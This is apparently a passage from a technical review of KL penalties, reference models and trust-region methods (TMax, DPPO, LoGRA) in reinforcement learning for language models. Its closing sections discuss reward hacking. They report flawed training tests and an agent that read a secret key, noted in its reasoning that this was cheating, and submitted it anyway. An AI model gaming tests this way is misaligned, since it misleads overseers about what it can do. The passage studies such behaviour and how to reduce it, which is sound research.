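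On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resetting the reference scored half a point higher than keeping it frozen for the smallest of three Qwen models, but half a point and 3.6 points lower for the larger two. The benefit evidently depends on the task.

### The case for and against moving the reference

The main argument for moving the reference is that a frozen reference with a fixed $\beta$ eventually blocks improvement. Lowering $\beta$ would also let the policy move further from a frozen reference, so the argument depends on results like those from the Reddit task, where a lower $\beta$ did not do as well as a moving reference.

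In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics to its best checkpoint, just before its validation scores began to fall, and resumed from there with a KL penalty. A penalty towards the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so they used the best checkpoint as the reference instead. This worked better, but coefficients up to 0.1 still only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by stopping the model from learning. Their method adds correct responses from the reference model to the training data, with optional resets.

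The argument against a moving reference is that it no longer limits total drift. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a failure in which the reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, while the KL to the frozen reference keeps climbing and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It warns that resetting the reference every 100 steps or so is safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. To preserve the base model's abilities, it recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier.

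A moving reference would also hide this failure, because the logged KL would stay low while the policy drifted from the original model. The danger is greatest when the reward comes from a learned model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score peaked at a certain distance from the original model, and a policy with a moving reference can pass that distance without its logged KL changing. Checking answers automatically reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the decline Huang and colleagues studied happened with rewards for correct answers.

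Someone who uses a moving reference can still measure total drift from the original model by running that model on responses from saved checkpoints. This takes one forward pass per batch, and the original weights don't have to stay in memory during training.

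## TMax, DPPO and LoGRA: controlling updates in recent language-model training

Several 2026 recipes for training agents use no reference model, whether frozen or updated to follow the policy. They instead limit how far the current policy moves from the sampling policy $\mu$, the model that generated the training data. In a standard PPO round, the sampling policy is the previous policy. On long agent tasks the two differ, and a run can collapse even though every update is small.

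### How the sampling policy and the previous policy come apart

One cause is stale data. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls takes far longer to finish an episode than the trainer takes to make an update. In asynchronous training, the generation servers keep producing episodes while the trainer changes the weights, so a batch may come from weights several updates old. Some systems also load new weights in the middle of an episode, so different weights generate different parts of it.

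The other cause is numerical mismatch. Training systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The programs round numbers and implement some operations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

For each token, the distance from the sampling policy splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

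An update controller measures only the first part, which is the current update. The second part contains the staleness and the mismatch. If the controller measured the KL from $\mu$ instead, it would also respond to the mismatch, which smaller updates cannot remove because it exists even when the weights are identical. For example, if mismatch alone came to 0.02 nats per token and the target were 0.01, the 2017 rule would keep doubling $\beta$.

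Small errors accumulate over long episodes. If mismatch shifts each token's log-probability at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability of a whole response would typically be off by about 5% for the 24-token responses of 2019 and by a factor of seven for 40,000 generated tokens.

### TMax: a small reference penalty, tried and dropped

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to do tasks in a computer terminal. Each episode could have up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens, and the reward came from automatic tests of the result. Training was asynchronous, with data up to four steps old. They set the coefficient on the KL to the reference model to zero. The recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks, from 20.5% to 29.6%.

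Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made three changes that helped:

- They computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which greatly reduced the largest gaps between the two programs' log-probabilities.
- They sampled 32 attempts per task instead of 8.
- They made the sandboxes in which the agents work more reliable. This alone could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

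In his lecture on regularization, Lambert, a co-author, says that a small reference penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. He also reports that instability increased when episodes had more than ten model turns and was absent below five. He concludes that the most important failure is now drift from the sampling policy rather than drift from the initial model.

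He gives no figures for the test, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The link with episode length fits his explanation, but longer episodes also give the sandboxes more chances to fail.

Ivison and colleagues' method of choosing final models also favours leaving the penalty out. They evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that scored highest on a smaller benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite. If a run collapses after its best checkpoint, the collapse wastes computing time but does not affect the result. A penalty that softens the collapse therefore helps little, while the reward lost to the penalty earlier in the run still counts in full. The penalty could be worthwhile in a run that has to keep improving for thousands of steps.

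### GLM-5 and Kimi K3

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University also dropped the penalty for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert quotes their explanation, from section 3.2 of their report, that they removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The evidence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is less direct. Lambert found no mention of KL in the reinforcement learning objective in its report and describes the recipe as having no reference policy.

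According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 instead set a limit relative to the sampling policy. GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, and Kimi K3 uses an interval for the log-ratio. Both methods remove tokens from the gradient when the training and sampling probabilities differ too much.

GLM-5's training may still keep it close to older versions of itself, though not through the reinforcement learning objective. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, with "On-Policy Cross-Stage Distillation" throughout to prevent forgetting. On-policy distillation minimizes the KL divergence from the model to a teacher on the model's own samples. If the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages, as the name suggests, this is the same kind of divergence as the KL to the reference model.

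Reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty before agent recipes did. Lambert lists DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 as 2025 reasoning recipes without one, while DeepSeek-R1 kept it. DAPO removed the penalty so that the model could explore freely during long chains of reasoning. The agent recipes added a stricter limit on divergence from the sampling policy.

### How DPPO decides which tokens to mask

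TMax takes its limit from Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, developed to replace PPO's clipping. DPPO measures total variation (TV), the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, or alternatively KL. Total variation is related to the probability ratio $r = \pi_\theta/\mu$ by

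$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\,|r(y) - 1|.$$

Clipping tests $|r-1|$ only for the sampled token, so Qi and colleagues describe it as a noisy one-sample estimate of the divergence. In the earlier three-token example, an update from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.72, 0.19, 0.09) has a total variation of 0.02. The one-sample estimates for the three tokens are 0.014, 0.025 and 0.05, with the largest for the rarest token.

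For each sampled token $y_t$, DPPO works as follows:

1. It takes the probability $\mu(y_t)$ that the generation program recorded and the current policy's probability $\pi_\theta(y_t)$.
2. It treats the vocabulary as having only two outcomes, this token and everything else. The total variation between the two policies is then $D_t = |\mu(y_t) - \pi_\theta(y_t)|$.
3. It checks whether the gradient would move the policy further from the sampling policy. This happens when the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1.
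4. If so, and if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, it removes the token from the gradient. Otherwise the token counts in full, multiplied by its ratio.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference from clipping with a rare token that becomes more likely and a common one that becomes less likely. The table applies TMax's threshold of 0.1 to their numbers:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
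| Probability | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Clipping at 0.8 to 1.2 | blocks further increase | allows further decrease |
| Two-outcome total variation | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Two-outcome KL | 0.009 nats | 0.181 nats |
| DPPO with threshold 0.1 | allows further increase | blocks further decrease |

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, a 2026 follow-up, describes the change as limiting the absolute shift in probability instead of the relative shift. A token to which the sampling policy gave a probability below 0.1 can therefore fall to zero without triggering TMax's mask.

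The two-outcome version can miss changes among the other tokens, so it can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. Qi and colleagues also tested a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. It performed about as well, so the two-outcome version, which needs less compute, seems to be enough.

DPPO has no KL coefficient $\beta$ and no other adaptive parameter. Like clipping, it stops a token from pushing the policy further from the sampling policy but does not pull it back. It also doesn't limit the total distance from the original model, because the sampling policy changes during training.

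The theory behind DPPO motivates a limit but cannot set its size. TRPO's bound becomes infinite without discounting, so Qi and colleagues derived one for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

$J$ is a policy's expected reward, $L$ is the gain estimated from the samples, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any position. With 40,000 tokens and a $D_{\max}$ of 0.1, the subtracted term is 32 million times $\xi$. A second bound instead subtracts $4\xi$ times the total variation summed over the response. The average total variation per token would still have to stay below about 0.000006 for this term to be smaller than $\xi$. TMax's threshold of 0.1 is therefore based on experiments.

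### What the DPPO experiments found

Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. Methods that did not limit the update collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are as low as $10^{-6}$. The mismatch between the two programs grew before the collapse. DPPO kept the mismatch low and came close to 100% accuracy.

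Qi and colleagues found that at most 0.5% of updates caused the instability in one training method. To stabilize it, they blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability after a bad response when that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. They suggest that strongly penalizing a high-probability token damages what the model has already learned.

Another experiment tested whether clipping limits learning on rare tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster when the clipping limits were removed for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but the model's outputs later lost their variety. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing both limits worked best, and DPPO does nearly the same for these tokens.

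In five larger comparisons on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. All the methods measured their limits from the sampling policy, so DPPO's advantage comes from how it measures the change rather than from the choice of starting point. Ivison and colleagues also found DPPO more stable than GRPO in pilot runs for TMax.

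### Which policy should the limit start from?

Many open-source trainers recompute the probabilities of the sampled tokens with the training program before the first gradient step, and measure the update from those. The mismatch is then left out of the measurement, though it remains in the data. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which takes about a quarter of the training compute.

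Hilton and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite in 2022. With stale data, measuring the update from a recent policy worked better than measuring it from the sampling policy. But their recent policy had newer weights, whereas the recomputed policy in Qi and colleagues' experiment has the same weights as the sampling policy and differs only in the software. Together, the experiments show that a limit need not keep the policy near outdated weights but should account for errors in the software. Asynchronous agent training has both problems, and neither experiment shows how to balance them.

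Recomputing the sampling probabilities at each gradient step hurts performance more in some cases than in others. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports only a slight drop.

A penalty can replace a mask. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline penalizes the KL from the current policy to the snapshot that generated the data, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. These models trained from scratch and had no reference model, so the penalty must have helped by limiting drift from the sampling policy. It is close to the 2017 penalty with a fixed $\beta$ and the KL reversed.

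Masking can also apply to whole responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the exact KL from the sampling policy to the current policy at every position and discards the response if any position exceeds the limit. This could waste many long episodes. If one token in 100,000 exceeded the limit at random, about a third of all 40,000-token episodes would be discarded. The exact KL also requires a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the probabilities for one such episode take up 12 gigabytes.

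### LoGRA: setting the step size from a predicted KL

*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a numerical budget for the KL per update. Its main aim is to save memory by storing compressed gradients. To keep the resulting updates from being too large, it predicts the KL of each update before making it.

Let $D$ be the proposed change to the weights. On a sample of text positions from the batch, the method calculates how fast each token's logit would change as the weights move in the direction $D$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between tokens matter. The predicted KL at sampling temperature 1 is half their variance, weighted by the current probabilities $p$ and averaged over positions $s$:

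$$q(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}(\dot z_v)\big],$$

where $\dot z_v$ is the rate of change of token $v$'s logit. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the step size, so the method multiplies the update by

$$\alpha = \min\big\{\alpha_{\max},\ \sqrt{\delta/q(D)}\big\},$$

with $\delta$ now standing for the KL budget. An update predicted to use four times the budget shrinks by half. One predicted to use a quarter of it doubles, unless that exceeds the cap $\alpha_{\max}$.

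In the three-token example, the update from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.72, 0.19, 0.09) has a predicted KL of 0.00110 nats and an actual KL of 0.00108. A KL budget of 0.00015 nats would shrink the update to 37% of its size. The prediction is less accurate for large updates. If all the logit changes were ten times as large, the predicted KL would be 0.110 nats and the actual KL would be 0.090.

Schulman and colleagues measure the KL after an update and adjust $\beta$ for the next one. LoGRA's rule scales the current update but never checks its predicted KL against the actual KL, so it would not correct a consistent error. However, LoGRA takes a single gradient step per batch, and its rule works in that setting, whereas a penalty on the KL per update has no effect.

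The prediction uses only the training program, so it can't detect a mismatch with the generation program. Staleness is less of a concern because LoGRA waits for the generation servers to receive each update before continuing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the budget by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with two seeds per setting. The figures are averages over steps 700 to 800:

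| KL budget per update | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 774 tokens |
| 0.0015 | 63.43% | 976 tokens |
| 0.00015 | 71.03% | 858 tokens |
| Falling from 0.0002 towards 0.00002 | 71.47% | 832 tokens |

The large KL budget clearly did harm, and accuracy fell during those runs. The small budget beat no KL control by only 0.73 points, which is less than the standard deviation of peak accuracy between seeds (more than one point) in the main experiments with a model of the same size. The runs without a KL budget were also restrained, because every update had a fixed size relative to the weights.

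Zhang and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show that KL control is necessary, because the runs without it were also stable. The declining budget alone may not explain the higher score, since they collected those runs separately and started them from a different value. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model for more than 1,100 steps with a falling budget and saw no lasting collapse, but this was a single run with no comparison run.

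### When a reference penalty is still worth its cost

None of these limits keeps the policy near its original model. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to reinforcement learning settings, warns that without regularization a model can move far from its pretrained distribution and exploit flaws in the reward function. Lambert's textbook also presents regularization as protection against over-optimizing a reward model. Limiting drift from the sampling policy would only delay the decline in true score that Gao and colleagues measured.

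The penalty's drawback is that it restricts exploits and discoveries alike. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the reference model passes 1% of the time. By the formula for the optimal policy, $\beta$ must be above about 0.22 to keep the trained policy from passing more than half the time. A typical coefficient such as 0.05 therefore does almost nothing to prevent cheating if the passes are cheats, while a coefficient of 0.22 would hold back the improvement that training should bring if they are correct solutions.

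The important question is therefore whether the rare responses with high scores are good. A learned reward model often gives such scores by mistake, whereas responses that score well on an automatic check of a mathematical answer are mostly correct. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees with a viewer who gave this as the reason for dropping the KL penalty, and adds that the Tülu 3 models learned mathematics this way without getting worse at other things.

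Without the penalty, the policy does not necessarily keep moving away from the reference. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with $\beta = 0$ in which the KL to the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the original policy.

Automatic tests can be exploited as well. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit the 14,601 tasks they had generated for TMax. The audit flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer. They repaired what they could and dropped the other faulty tasks. Training on the repaired tasks gave a score of 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, up from 59.8% before the repair. Unlike a reference penalty, better tests reduce cheating without holding back correct solutions.

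The repair did not remove the behaviour entirely. Ivison and colleagues lightly checked the 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark attempts and found two clear cases of cheating, both of which scored zero. In one, the agent read a secret key from the program it was supposed to attack, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained under a reference penalty, so nobody knows whether such a penalty would have helped.

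Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, training two chat models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. The reward rose faster than with GRPO and ended higher, but faster exploitation of the reward model could look the same. Better evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test in which another language model compares answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's win rate there was 80.9%, adjusted for response length, which suggests that the gains in reward were at least partly real. However, a single score after training cannot show whether quality had peaked earlier in the run.
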